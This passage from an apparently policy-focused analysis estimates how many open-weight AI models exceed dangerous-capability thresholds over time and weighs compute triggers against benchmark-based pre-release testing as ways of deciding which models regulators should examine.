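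### Why the share rises

The strictest mark fails none of the older models and all of the newest:

| Year of release | Open models with scores | At or above Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 0 |
| 2024 | 30 | 0 |
| 2025 | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| 2026, to late May | 4 | 4 (100%) |

The 100% partly reflects selection, since Epoch had mostly scored large flagship models from 2026. But the trend would be the same in any fair sample, because the pass mark stays at 143.4 while the models improve.

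The leading open models reach a given score some time after the first closed model does, and Gemma-class models take longer still. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to pass the score that Opus 4 would later get. Qwen3-235B Thinking passed it four months later, in July, and Qwen 3.5 35B after 11 months, in February 2026. Even if open models never close the gap, they eventually pass any fixed score.

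Open models should follow the same pattern with the hacking mark, which GPT-5.3-Codex set in February 2026. With the same two lags, the leading open models would match its general score in June 2026 and Gemma-class models would match it in January 2027. GLM-5.2 was still three points short in June. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so three points take two to three months. If Gemma-class models lag by a year and a half, the longest estimate for small models, they would reach the score in August 2027.

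The share of open models that fail can rise sharply even when scores rise steadily, because most models score near the average and so pass the mark within a short time of each other. Suppose that newly released open models average 20 points below the mark, that their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12, and that the average rises by 14 points a year. In the first year, 5% of new models score above the mark and fail. The share is 31% a year later and 75% after two years.

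Those inputs are made up, and the real average probably rises more slowly, since people keep publishing very small models for phones and simple tasks. The share among all models ever released also lags behind the share among new ones, because old models stay in the count. In Epoch's table it was 0% at the end of 2024, 6% a year later and 11% in May 2026. Even with this lag, the share changes enough in a year that a reassuring figure shouldn't be quoted the next year without a new count.

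The mark could reasonably rise as defences improve, because a given level of ability does less harm if software companies fix flaws faster and laboratories screen orders better. But someone has to show that defences have improved before raising it, and the fact that many models now exceed the mark isn't evidence of that.

### The average and the maximum

These numbers can be read as showing that nearly all open models pass, so testing requirements should apply to only a few. In every population except recent flagships, at least three quarters of the models fall below even the strictest threshold, as do more than 99% of all uploads. Making every hobbyist who publishes a fine-tune pay for a biology evaluation would be very expensive and find almost nothing. Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered approach like this, in which a model's openness depends on its assessed risk.

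On the other reading, the share hardly matters, because one irreversible release is enough to give attackers a dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Attackers can then use the most capable model anyone has published, however cautious the other developers are.

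It can be true both that 99.9% of open models are safe and that at least one is probably dangerous. For example, if each of 1,500 original models had an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 78% chance (1 − 0.999^1500) that at least one was.

A single release can also raise the maximum a lot, even though adding one model to 1,500 barely changes the average. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 732 points more than the three-month-older Kimi K2.6 on a private test of long office projects, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If these ratings have their usual meaning, judges would prefer K3's work more than 98% of the time.

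The second reading is a better guide to how dangerous open models are, though the first is more useful for deciding whom regulators should ask for tests. The two are mostly compatible, because if the maximum matters most, the tests should go to models that might raise it. In Epoch's table, only four open models above the Opus 4 mark set a new record in the nine months from July 2025 to April 2026. Testing one model every two or three months, before release, isn't a heavy burden on an industry of this size.

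It is hard to know which models would fail before anyone has tested them. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a popular trigger because developers know it in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Epoch gives compute estimates for six of the nine open models above the Opus 4 mark, and all six are below the EU threshold, at between 4 and 6 × 10^24. The open models in the table that exceed the threshold are Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Mistral Large 2, all from 2024, which score about 128 or 129. A compute trigger at that level would therefore have picked three models that pass and missed six that fail.

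A quick, cheap run of public benchmarks would work better, followed by full testing of any model that scores close to the best open model so far. Full testing should also cover the best model in each size class, because if a Gemma-class model reached the hacking threshold, anyone with a gaming graphics card could run a model with that ability.

Even this would miss models that become dangerous when other people train them further after release. A test also achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. Zhang writes that governments have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.
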